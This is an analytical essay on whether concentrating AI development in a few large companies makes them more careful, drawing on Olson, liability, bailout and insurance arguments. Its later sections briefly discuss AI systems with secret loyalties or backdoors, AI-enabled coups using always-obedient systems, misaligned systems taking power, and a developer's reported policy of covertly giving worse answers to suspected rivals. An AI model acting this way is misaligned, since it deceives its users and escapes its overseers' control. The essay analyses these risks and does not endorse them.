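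Olson called the warlord's stake an *encompassing interest*, which can be measured as the share the ruler collects of any increase in national income. A ruler whose share is one third will spend on public goods until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to that income, since one of the three comes back in taxes. In general, a ruler whose share is *s* stops spending when the last dollar adds 1/*s* dollars. The same rule limits the damage the ruler will do, because the ruler stops taking from society when the last dollar taken costs society 1/*s* dollars. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop taking until the cost to society reaches at least a hundred times what it gains.

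By this measure, even the largest companies have a narrow interest. A company that earned $500 billion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion would have a share of half a per cent. If its income rose and fell with the economy, it would have reason to give up a profitable activity only when each dollar it gained cost the world more than $200. Its interest would be about as narrow as those of the lobbies Olson had in mind.

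The company still has far more to lose from a catastrophe than a small one does. If a disaster cut world income by a tenth for a year, the company would lose $50 billion, so it would pay up to $500 million to reduce the probability by one percentage point. A company earning $5 million a year would pay up to $5,000. The same reduction would be worth $100 billion to the world, so both companies would pay much too little, but the large company would still find it worthwhile to spend $100 million on safety research that achieved it.

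This advantage depends on the precaution costing both companies the same. Safety research may do so, but delay costs a larger company more. Stopping sales for a week would cost either company about 2 per cent of its yearly income, while a one-point fall in the risk of the disaster is worth only a tenth of a per cent, so neither would stop, whatever its size. An encompassing interest is therefore a better reason to expect large companies to pay for research, testing and security than to expect them to slow down.

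Olson's argument also requires a long time horizon. A ruler who cares only about surviving the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and so behaves like a roving bandit. A company that expects a competitor to overtake it within a year has a similar reason to ignore what happens afterwards. Much of Olson's argument also treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, but Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether Stalin and Mao fitted that description. Companies probably fit it better than dictators do, though a founder with a controlling stake may have other aims.

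Even when the theory holds, it supports only one of the two kinds of stability. Olson argued that the same self-interest that leads a ruler to keep order also leads him to extract as much as he can from his subjects. An AI company with a large share in the economy might likewise guard against a collapse while charging everyone monopoly prices. On Olson's account, a democratic majority has reason to take less, because its members earn wages and profits as well as collecting taxes. Suppose a tax rate of a third brings in the most revenue, and the majority earns a third of national income in the market. At that rate, a tax rise that collects one more dollar also reduces national income by three dollars. A dictator gains that dollar but loses a dollar of tax on the lost income, so he breaks even. The majority also loses a dollar of its own earnings, so it prefers a lower tax. If an encompassing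 interest is the reason to trust large institutions with AI, it is a stronger reason to trust democratic governments than companies.

### Reputation

Companies can lose customers long before anyone takes them to court. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a firm keep its promises. In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality before they buy it, so a firm can sell a poor product at the price of a good one. But all its customers find out before the next round of purchases, and none comes back. For an AI developer, this kind of cheating might mean releasing a model with much less safety testing than it had promised.

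The firm compares a single large profit with the smaller profits it would earn every year by staying honest. If *r* is the yearly interest rate, honesty pays when

profit from cheating once < yearly profit from honest trade × (1 + *r*) ÷ *r*

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a firm that makes $1 billion a year honestly will keep its word unless it can make more than $21 billion by breaking it. If its managers expect a rival to displace the firm soon, and therefore discount future profits at 50 per cent a year, that threshold falls to $3 billion.

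A firm that makes no profit from honest trade has nothing to lose by cheating, so Klein and Leffler concluded that perfect competition can make cheating inevitable. Buyers have to pay more than the competitive price for the firm's promise to be credible. This is an argument for concentration, since a few sellers with scarce compute can charge such prices more easily than a hundred sellers in a price war. It applies less clearly to a developer that isn't yet profitable. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so its reputation is valuable mainly for the profits it hopes to make later.

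Investments can also keep a firm honest, but only if it would lose them along with its customers. Klein and Leffler excluded anything the firm could resell or use elsewhere. Money spent on a brand is lost when the brand fails, but while chips are scarce, a developer whose model had lost its customers could still rent out its data centres, as xAI did with Colossus 1. The compute that makes these companies large is therefore a poor guarantee that they will behave well.

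Klein and Leffler assumed that customers learn of bad quality quickly and at no cost. When they don't, a larger firm may have somewhat more to fear from selling a bad product, because a customer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from it too and to share their experiences. But Askell and colleagues doubted that customers could judge AI systems at all, since airline passengers can't assess aviation software, and neural networks are even harder to explain. Customers could wait for accidents and then switch, but that would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

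Customers may also overlook harm to other people. Askell and colleagues cited Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as the people inside. Car buyers share the danger from bad brakes, but a business that uses AI to write software may not care whether the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital.

Too much concentration also weakens a company's incentive to protect its reputation. A monopolist has large profits to protect, but its customers have nowhere else to go. Vipra and Korinek warned that firms in concentrated markets have less reason to invest in quality. Askell and colleagues thought that a developer able to keep out all later competitors would still have some market incentive to develop AI responsibly, but a weaker one. The incentive should therefore be strongest when there are a handful of profitable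 companies and customers can switch between them.

### Existing profits

An established company may hesitate to launch a new product because it would take sales from the company's old one. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year from its current AI service and could replace it with a riskier one that would make $12 billion. The company would gain $2 billion a year, while a newcomer that won the whole market with the riskier service would gain $12 billion. If the launch also carried $3 billion a year in expected legal costs, the newcomer would go ahead and the established company would not.

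The effect is weakest for the most profitable systems, where caution might matter most. If the new service would make $100 billion, the established company gains $90 billion and the newcomer $100 billion, and $3 billion will deter neither of them. The desire to protect old profits may therefore delay a modest improvement, but it would hardly delay a system that its developer expected to transform the economy.

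The effect also requires some security from competitors. If a rival is about to launch the riskier service, the established company will lose its $10 billion whether it acts or not, so it has as much to gain from launching as a newcomer does. The effect applies more to companies with large older businesses, such as Google with its search advertising, than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little besides their models. Even in a secure monopoly, it discourages new products in general, including safer ones.

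Monopolists usually sell less than competing firms would, in order to keep prices high. Vipra and Korinek also mentioned that this could be good for society if every use of AI carries some risk of harm to others. But leading developers don't seem to be restricting their output this way. Anthropic's fast-rising spending on compute makes sense only if it wants to sell far more.

### Fewer companies to watch

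Governments can force companies to be careful, and this is easier when there are few companies. Vipra and Korinek attributed the point to AI safety researchers and accepted in their own summary that a highly competitive market makes monitoring difficult. A regulator with fifty inspectors can send ten to each of five developers, but if there are a hundred developers, half will get none. Regulation can also correct the weak incentives of firms with few assets. As Shavell noted, a firm that must take precautions before it may operate will take them even if it could not pay for an accident.

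Large companies sometimes ask for regulation. Digital Planet's *What Trump Doesn't Get About AI Innovation* (2025) argues that technology giants want more regulation because they know guardrails help innovation. Microsoft had earlier called for rules on facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explained that a company may not find safeguards against misuse worth their cost if it faces no liability and no law requires them. If a law requires every company to have these safeguards, paying for them no longer puts a company at a disadvantage to its competitors.

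A large company might support a rule because it makes AI safer, because it keeps competitors out, or for both reasons. Vipra and Korinek observed that many compliance costs are fixed, so large companies can bear them more easily than small ones. We can't tell a company's motive from its support alone, although it would be more convincing if it asked for rules that fell mainly on itself.

Monitoring a few developers works only if the regulator understands what it finds and can act on it. Askell and colleagues thought that regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, that even developers struggled to measure how dangerous a system was, and that companies could move abroad to escape national rules. Vipra and Korinek added that the money at stake in a concentrated market encourages lobbying, which can leave the regulator serving the companies it is supposed to control. Having fewer developers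 therefore makes inspection cheaper, but it also gives each developer more to gain from influencing the inspectors and more money to spend on doing so.

### Fewer people deciding

A small number of developers could be safer even if large companies were no more careful than small ones. Some mistakes need only one person to make them, such as releasing a dangerous model that nobody can then recall. If each of *n* developers makes such a mistake with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is

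1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 4.9 per cent with five developers and 63 per cent with a hundred. Each of the five would need about an 18 per cent chance of error for their combined risk to match that of the hundred.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any member of a group can go ahead with an initiative alone and each acts on their own judgment, somebody will go ahead more often than is best, even if they all want what is best for everyone. This happens because people misjudge the harm by different amounts and, as *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* summarises the argument, those who underestimate it are the most likely to act. The most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, and the larger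 the group, the more optimistic that member tends to be.

Having fewer developers helps less when the danger is less obvious. Each developer might have only a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a release that almost anyone would recognise as reckless. But if the case is close and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe, the probability that at least one of five goes ahead is 58 per cent. The release would therefore still be more likely than not, even if the number of developers were cut from a hundred to five.

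The calculation also assumes that developers' mistakes are independent. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so a danger that one misses may well escape the others. If they all made the same mistakes, the probability that at least one errs would be 1 per cent, whether there were five developers or a hundred. Suppose instead that about half of each developer's 1 per cent chance of error comes from blind spots that all of them share. The probability is then about 3 per cent for five developers and 40 per cent for a hundred. Reducing the number of developers therefore still helps a great deal, as long as a fair part of their errors is independent.

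Counting mistakes without weighing their harm favours a small group of developers. A company that runs a million copies of a faulty model can do more damage than one that runs 39. If harm were proportional to the number of copies, and the total number of copies were the same, five large developers would cause as much expected harm as a hundred small ones. The advantage of having few decision-makers therefore applies mainly to actions that do the same damage whoever takes them, such as publishing a dangerous model's parameters.

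Having few decision-makers can also block good decisions. If each developer has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting an initiative that would help society, a single developer will go ahead 70 per cent of the time, while at least one of five independent developers will do so 99.8 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action. Which effect matters more depends on whether others can undo a mistake. Society can usually drop a useless product, and a developer that wrongly rejected a good idea can adopt it later, but nobody can take back a released file that thousands of people have copied.

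Bostrom and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require a small group. Under their *principle of conformity*, members would avoid acting alone on their own judgment. A hundred developers could lower the risk by agreeing that none would publish a model if most of the others thought it dangerous, while five that ignored one another's warnings would still face it. But five developers can reach such an agreement more easily than a hundred. Olson similarly argued that small groups can often provide public goods voluntarily, because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can see whether the others are doing their part.

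## The case that size does not bring caution

People who reject the claim that size makes companies more cautious can accept that a large company has more to lose than a small one. They object that even the largest company has far less to lose than everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, and that its owners and managers may have reasons to ignore even the company's own losses.

### Harms beyond any company's assets

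A company can lose no more than it is worth. That limit hardly mattered in the earlier liability example, because many companies are worth more than the $10 billion harm. Suppose instead that an AI system could do $100 trillion of harm, about a year's output of the world economy. A precaution that cuts the probability of that harm by one percentage point is worth $1 trillion to the world, but a company worth $1 trillion would pay no more than $10 billion for it.

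| Possible harm | Value to the world of a one-point fall in risk | Most a $10 billion company would pay | Most a $1 trillion company would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 million | $10 billion |

Size still helps in the bottom row, where the larger company would pay a hundred times as much as the smaller one. If $5 billion of security work would cut the risk by a point, only the larger company would pay for it. But it would refuse any precaution that cost more than $10 billion, such as a long delay to a product it expected to earn tens of billions.

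For smaller disasters, the largest companies have enough at stake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many start-ups would go bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which have grown a great deal since then, might have had to ask their investors for more money. Trout had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. Trout thought Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and looked for the problem in competition and company decision-making.

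A company's market value is also a poor measure of what its victims could collect. Investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion in early 2026, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, but much of that value depended on expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out before any court ruled. The prospect of that loss still gives owners a reason to be careful. However, they might lose nearly as much if a competitor caused the disaster because, as Trout points out, one developer's carelessness could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Each developer therefore pays for all of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rivals.

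### Debts and gambles

Shareholders have *limited liability*, meaning they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the company owes a lot, they may prefer a gamble that makes the company less valuable on average.

Suppose an AI developer can choose between a careful plan and a fast one. The careful plan makes the company worth $100 billion for certain. The fast plan has a 40 per cent chance of making it worth $180 billion and a 60 per cent chance of leaving it worth $20 billion, for an average of $84 billion.

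| Average outcome | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, if the company owes nothing | $100 billion | $84 billion |
| Shareholders, if the company owes $90 billion | $10 billion | $36 billion |
| Lenders, if the company owes $90 billion | $90 billion | $48 billion |

The shareholders choose the careful plan if the company has no debts, but the fast one if it owes $90 billion, because they then keep everything above $90 billion if the plan succeeds and the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. In this example, they switch once the debts pass about $47 billion. Any harm the fast plan does to the public would add to these losses, and the shareholders ignore that harm entirely if the company is already bankrupt.

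Promises to buy computing power can have a similar effect. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office put OpenAI's commitments at nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about $175 billion a year (*Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026). The company had projected 2025 revenue of $13 billion. Only very fast growth could close that gap, so OpenAI would be unable to pay if it grew slowly and safely. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion put it in a similar position, although its revenue is now much higher. Commitments are not quite debts, since a buyer can sometimes renegotiate them, and a supplier can find another customer while chips are scarce.

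Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners want to avoid bankruptcy because it would take their firm's future profits as well as its present assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, this makes them more careful, sometimes more than is best for society. If poor profits are the most likely cause, they cut spending on care to stay in business, and take even less care than their limited assets would suggest. Trout judges that many AI start-ups fear falling behind their competitors more than a rare catastrophe.

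This argument applies to large companies only if they borrow heavily. Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their expansion from existing businesses. But Schiff (2026) warned in *No AI company is too big to fail* that the largest technology companies were borrowing more while having less cash left over from their operations. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or restricting what a borrower may do, but they have no similar reason to protect the public from harms that would rarely prevent repayment.

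### Expecting a rescue

A company will also take less care if it expects the government to cover its losses. If the owners of the $1 trillion company think there is a 50% chance that the government would cover all their losses after a disaster, they will pay at most $5 billion for the precaution instead of $10 billion. Governments are more likely to rescue large companies than small ones, so this expectation can offset some of the caution that comes from having more to lose.

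Trout calls the problem *charity hazard* and gives two conditions for it to arise in AI. A disaster must be serious enough to force the government to respond, and officials must regard the industry as too important to the economy or national security to let it collapse. Trout thought the first condition already held and the second was becoming more likely. Instead of bailing the company out, the government could pay for emergency services and relief for victims, or give the company cheap loans and contracts to help it recover. A disaster might instead provoke a backlash and much stricter regulation, and a company that expected this would have a reason to be more careful.

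Most of the public argument has been about a financial crash rather than an accident. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips. Quartz reported that she withdrew the remark in less than a day, and officials told Bloomberg that they were not considering the idea (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and pointed out that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models. His reasoning supports competition, because a promise to let one developer fail would be much harder to believe if the industry shrank to one or two and a failed developer could not easily be replaced.

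Within weeks, Sacks also warned that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth. A reversal would risk a recession, he wrote, and "we can't afford to go backwards". Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets Institute's report, saw such remarks as early steps towards a bailout. Leicht observed in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI's deals across the American economy had begun to make the failure of leading developers feel unthinkable.

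Others doubt that AI companies are too big to fail. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argued that technology companies are unlike banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Scherer agreed that a technology crash would be less likely than a banking crisis to spread from one company to the next, and opposed a rescue partly for that reason. Politicians might attempt one anyway because, by his own figures, eight American technology companies made up 36 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in March 2026, and about 60 per cent of Americans owned shares.

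By late 2026, opponents of an AI bailout wanted Congress to rule one out in advance. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, asked Democrats to reject one under any circumstances. Schiff, a Democratic senator, called on Congress to tell investors that they would bear their own losses. He wrote after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia; the sector lost $500 billion in value in the scandal's first six days. But a promise not to bail out the industry is easy to make before a crisis, and a later Congress could still vote for a rescue. Trout argues that governments can't credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail.

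The federal government already has a growing financial interest in the AI industry. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. In June 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In October, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). As a shareholder in an AI company, the government could press for more caution, but it would also lose money if it let the company fail or fined it heavily.

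The effect of a rescue on caution also depends on who is rescued. If the state pays the lenders but lets the shareholders lose everything, the shareholders have no direct reason to be careless. But the company can borrow more cheaply because lenders expect to be repaid. If it borrows more as a result, the larger debt makes gambles more attractive to shareholders, as in the example of the fast plan.

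### Managers and divisions

So far the argument has treated a company as one person who weighs costs and benefits. In practice, managers decide how much to spend on safety, and what is good for them may not be good for the owners.

Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion a year. A manager who expects to stay for four years has about a 3.9 per cent chance of seeing the catastrophe without the precaution, and about 2 per cent with it. In roughly 98 cases out of 100, the spending makes no difference during the manager's tenure except to reduce profits by $4 billion. Owners who plan to hold their shares for decades might gladly pay for the precaution, but the manager has little to gain from it.

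Trout cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profits. John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, attributes this partly to short time horizons. Managers hold a post for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

Pay can make this worse. A manager whose bonus depends on the share price gains when a risky launch succeeds and, at worst, loses the bonus and the job when it fails. Many of OpenAI's staff also have a stake in its success. Warren's office cited reports that the company paid an average of $1.5 million per employee in stock. Employees who can sell their shares next year gain from whatever raises the price before then, while having to hold them for ten years would give them a reason to care about the long term.

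Large companies also have divisions that compete with one another. The head of a product division gets the credit for a successful launch, while the whole company would bear the damage from a disaster. If the division earns a twentieth of the company's profits, its head may worry about only a twentieth of the damage. When a safety team uses chips for testing, a product team can't use them to serve customers, and the product team can show how much revenue it is losing. A start-up with thirty employees has less of this problem, because everyone suffers if the company fails.

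Owners can reduce these conflicts by delaying bonuses, taking them back after an accident or giving a safety team the power to stop a launch. A founder with a controlling stake, such as Zuckerberg, doesn't have to worry about losing the job in four years. But Trout, citing research on overconfidence, expects it to be common among the founders of AI start-ups. Older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to manage rare risks better, which suggests that experience matters as well as size.

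### Who pays for a safer model

Businesses that build on a large developer's model might be expected to pay for safety, since they suffer when the model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this with a formal model in which one company provides an AI model to several competing firms. One such firm might be a travel agency that uses the AI model as a chatbot and loses customers when it gives bad legal advice.

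The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms decide whether to spend more on safety themselves, then compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but don't directly harm the provider, which gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

Tsoy found that the provider may spend too little, even from the industry's point of view. Its work makes the model safer for every firm, but in bargaining it gets only part of the resulting profit. If the firms pay a fixed subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the shortfall is

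provider's investment ÷ investment that is best for the industry = φ^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its general safety training carries over to the firms' particular tasks. If both are one half, the provider invests only a quarter of what would maximise the industry's combined profit. The firms would all gain by paying it to invest more, but they don't do so when each bargains separately.

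The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. But competition also leaves them with less profit to protect, so stronger competition can reduce total investment in safety. In these results, the firm that invests too little is the large provider on which every other firm depends, though they don't show that either concentrated or competitive markets are safer in general.

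A company that uses its AI model in its own products, as Google does, would avoid part of the problem because it keeps the whole benefit. Tsoy's analysis also leaves out catastrophes and covers only common errors that more training data can reduce. The incentive to prevent catastrophes is probably even weaker, because most victims would not be customers.

### Rules that protect large companies

If markets don't make companies careful enough, governments can regulate them. When large companies ask for regulation, critics suspect them of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In May 2023, Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable AI systems. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, replied the next month in *Why AI Will Save the World* that some AI executives stood to profit from a cartel of government-approved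 suppliers.

The charge has some force because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is a fifth of revenue for a start-up making $50 million a year, but only about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the rules only to the largest developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of $100 million spent on compute to train frontier models.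 Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to adopt California's revenue threshold instead.

Few small developers could come under these laws by accident. Even if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic, renting enough H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations would cost about $41 million at November 2026 prices. The group with $1 million could afford about a fortieth of that. As chips improve, more small developers will be able to exceed the compute threshold, but the revenue threshold will still exempt them from the heavier duties.

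These thresholds are a good answer to the charge that safety laws in general protect incumbents, though not to every version of it. A licence that every developer needed would still keep newcomers out. A company about to reach $500 million in revenue also faces new costs that its larger rivals can absorb more easily. And because the rules apply only to large developers, a small one with a dangerous model faces fewer checks. California's law also does little to change the financial incentives of the companies it covers, since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the threshold.

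### Compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes compulsory insurance as a stronger remedy. A premium turns a rare future loss into a cost in this year's accounts, so even a manager who plans to leave soon has to consider it. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage. An insurer needs to charge at least $20 million a year to cover the expected loss. If better testing halves the risk, the developer can save $10 million a year, provided the insurer can verify the improvement.

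Trout expects little benefit from a law that makes many companies buy about $100 million of insurance and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers could comply by insuring themselves through subsidiaries, called captives, while smaller ones would have to buy policies on the market. Trout would instead ban captives and require only the few leading developers to have at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Because smaller developers would be exempt, this would also address much of the worry about barriers to entry.

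Insurers probably wouldn't offer such policies willingly. The insurers Trout spoke to might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount per year, but Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. Trout proposes that the developers form a jointly owned insurer, under the threat that the government will otherwise make the insurance industry provide the cover. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to check the others' safety, and the insurer could pay for research that no single developer would fund.

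Insurers also have little evidence for pricing the risk. They can set premiums by the size of a developer's operations, which would discourage very large deployments, but they would struggle to reward one developer for being more careful than another. Trout admits that insurers have done badly with dangers nobody had thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even a good estimate of the risk might not improve practice if courts hold developers liable only for falling below the industry's usual standards. A single insurer for the whole industry could then save money by keeping those standards low.

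Insurance can't cover the worst harms either. The $20 billion that Trout treats as the commercial limit is one five-thousandth of a $100 trillion catastrophe. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, which would cover about 1 per cent of it. Trout hopes that measures against smaller disasters would also make the largest ones less likely, which is plausible only where both have the same causes. Trout has also suggested that governments charge developers a premium for the risks that no insurer will take. The premium would in effect tax dangerous activity, and it could reflect the whole harm, not only what a company can pay. But setting it would still require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

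## The case that concentration is itself a danger

Even if the worries about incentives are mistaken, and a few institutions run nearly all of the world's AI without a serious accident, some critics would object because they fear what those institutions could do on purpose. They could spy on people, cut them off from a technology they depend on or take power from them, and this becomes easier the better their AI works.

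Even Dario Amodei, who heads a leading AI developer, told a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). He also saw "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading the companies, and if he is right, those leaders were not chosen for their caution.

### Rivals who can expose wrongdoing

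A company's competitors have the skill to notice when it does something wrong and a commercial reason to say so. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that society would lose this check if only one project remained. They worry particularly about *secret loyalties*, hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developer or a small group of people. Such a system might give advice that subtly favours the group, or contain a backdoor.

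If each rival that studies a company's model has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a secret loyalty, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of four rivals will find it. The real figure would probably rise more slowly with the number of rivals, because they use similar tests and can't see inside one another's models. But competition can also weaken a company's internal checks. Hadshar and Davidson concede that a chief executive in a fierce race could more easily justify skipping them.

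Rivals may also prefer to keep quiet. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei has warned that the money and power at stake will tempt AI leaders to play down risks and hide alarming test results. If one developer's carelessness could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Trout argued, its competitors will feel some of the same temptation.

### Access on the holder's terms

If one seller turns a customer away, the customer can go to another. Competing companies also have a strong reason to sell their best models quickly and cheaply, while a sole holder could keep the best ones for itself. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind systems much more powerful than today's chatbots, and they expect that people without access to such systems would have far less control over their own lives.

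In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, sees an early example of this danger in a policy Anthropic adopted that year. Under the policy, Anthropic's product could give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski was less troubled by the decision than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

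Public criticism worked in this case, which suggests that a large developer still has to listen to its users. But users can't object to a hidden restriction until they learn about it. Anthropic's customers could also have moved to a competitor, whereas a sole supplier would have less reason to respond to complaints.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may resign or leak the plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The danger is greatest when the AI systems obey only an institution's leaders, when they have secret loyalties, or when a small group has sole access to the most powerful ones.

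Suppose that an illegal order has to pass through 20 officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and that a single refusal stops it. The order gets through about 12 per cent of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the officers, it gets through 59 per cent of the time. Developers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders, but the people in charge of the training might themselves be planning a coup.

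Such a coup would take a lot of AI labour, and therefore a lot of compute. The scarcity of compute that stops a criminal gang from running a million copies of an AI also leaves citizens with little AI of their own to resist a government or company that turns against them. Zuckerberg hopes that large institutions would restrain bad actors, but that hope doesn't address the case where one of those institutions is the bad actor.

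A coup could also lead to the kind of accident that cautious institutions are supposed to prevent. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power, with few people to keep those systems under control. If the systems were *misaligned*, meaning their goals differed from those their developers intended, they could then take power for themselves.

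### Amodei on AI companies

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He thought large, established actors seeking power were probably a much greater worry than individuals or small groups bent on destruction. People who argue for leaving AI to large institutions usually worry more about the individuals and small groups.

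Amodei included AI companies on the list because they control data centres, know best how to use their models and, in some cases, reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He thought that they lacked the legitimacy and machinery of a state, so much of what they would need to do to build a dictatorship would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. But they could use their products to "brainwash" their customers. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could control such companies, since it is designed to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

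Amodei also feared that a few people could become rich enough to control government policy without breaking any law. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 per cent of America's yearly output, equivalent to roughly $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's fortune had already passed that. Amodei could imagine companies in AI and related industries earning about $3 trillion a year. He argued that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, which gives them leverage they would lose if AI did most of the work.

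An executive has little reason to exaggerate the danger of companies like his own, so this part of the essay deserves some weight. His remedies are less impartial, since the one he considers perhaps the most important, keeping advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, would also protect American developers from competition. He defends it as a way to stop an authoritarian state from gaining a lead that nobody could close. Yet he also warns that a balance of power between states would not protect people from their own governments, which could still use AI against them.

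### One flaw in every copy

Concentration can also make an honest mistake more damaging. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warn that monopoly in AI can threaten national security and resilience. If everyone relies on the same model, its faults affect them all, and they have no alternative when it fails.

Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same AI model to check prescriptions, and the model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that makes it useless. If the hospitals instead split equally among five models, each with the same independent chance of such a fault, some hospitals lose the service in 4.9 per cent of years. But the chance that all of them lose it at once falls from one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

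On average, the same number of hospital systems fail with five models as with one. The five models are safer only if a widespread failure does disproportionate harm, which is likely because hospitals with a working system can help the others. If harm grows with the square of the share of hospitals affected, the five models cause about a fifth as much harm on average as the single model. To match that, a single provider would have to make its model about five times as reliable as each of the five.

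Having many AI models on the market can provide less protection than it appears to. Developers may introduce the same flaw by using similar methods, and a fault in one cloud company's data centres can stop several models at once. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) found concentration within and across several layers of the AI supply chain.

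### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson asked what would happen if the US government merged all Western AGI projects into one, or shut down all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly meant American, because they expected no other serious contenders outside China. They compared the effects on racing, information security and power.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, but Hadshar and Davidson expected this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Companies also sometimes compete to look safer, by publishing safety research or examining each other's systems.

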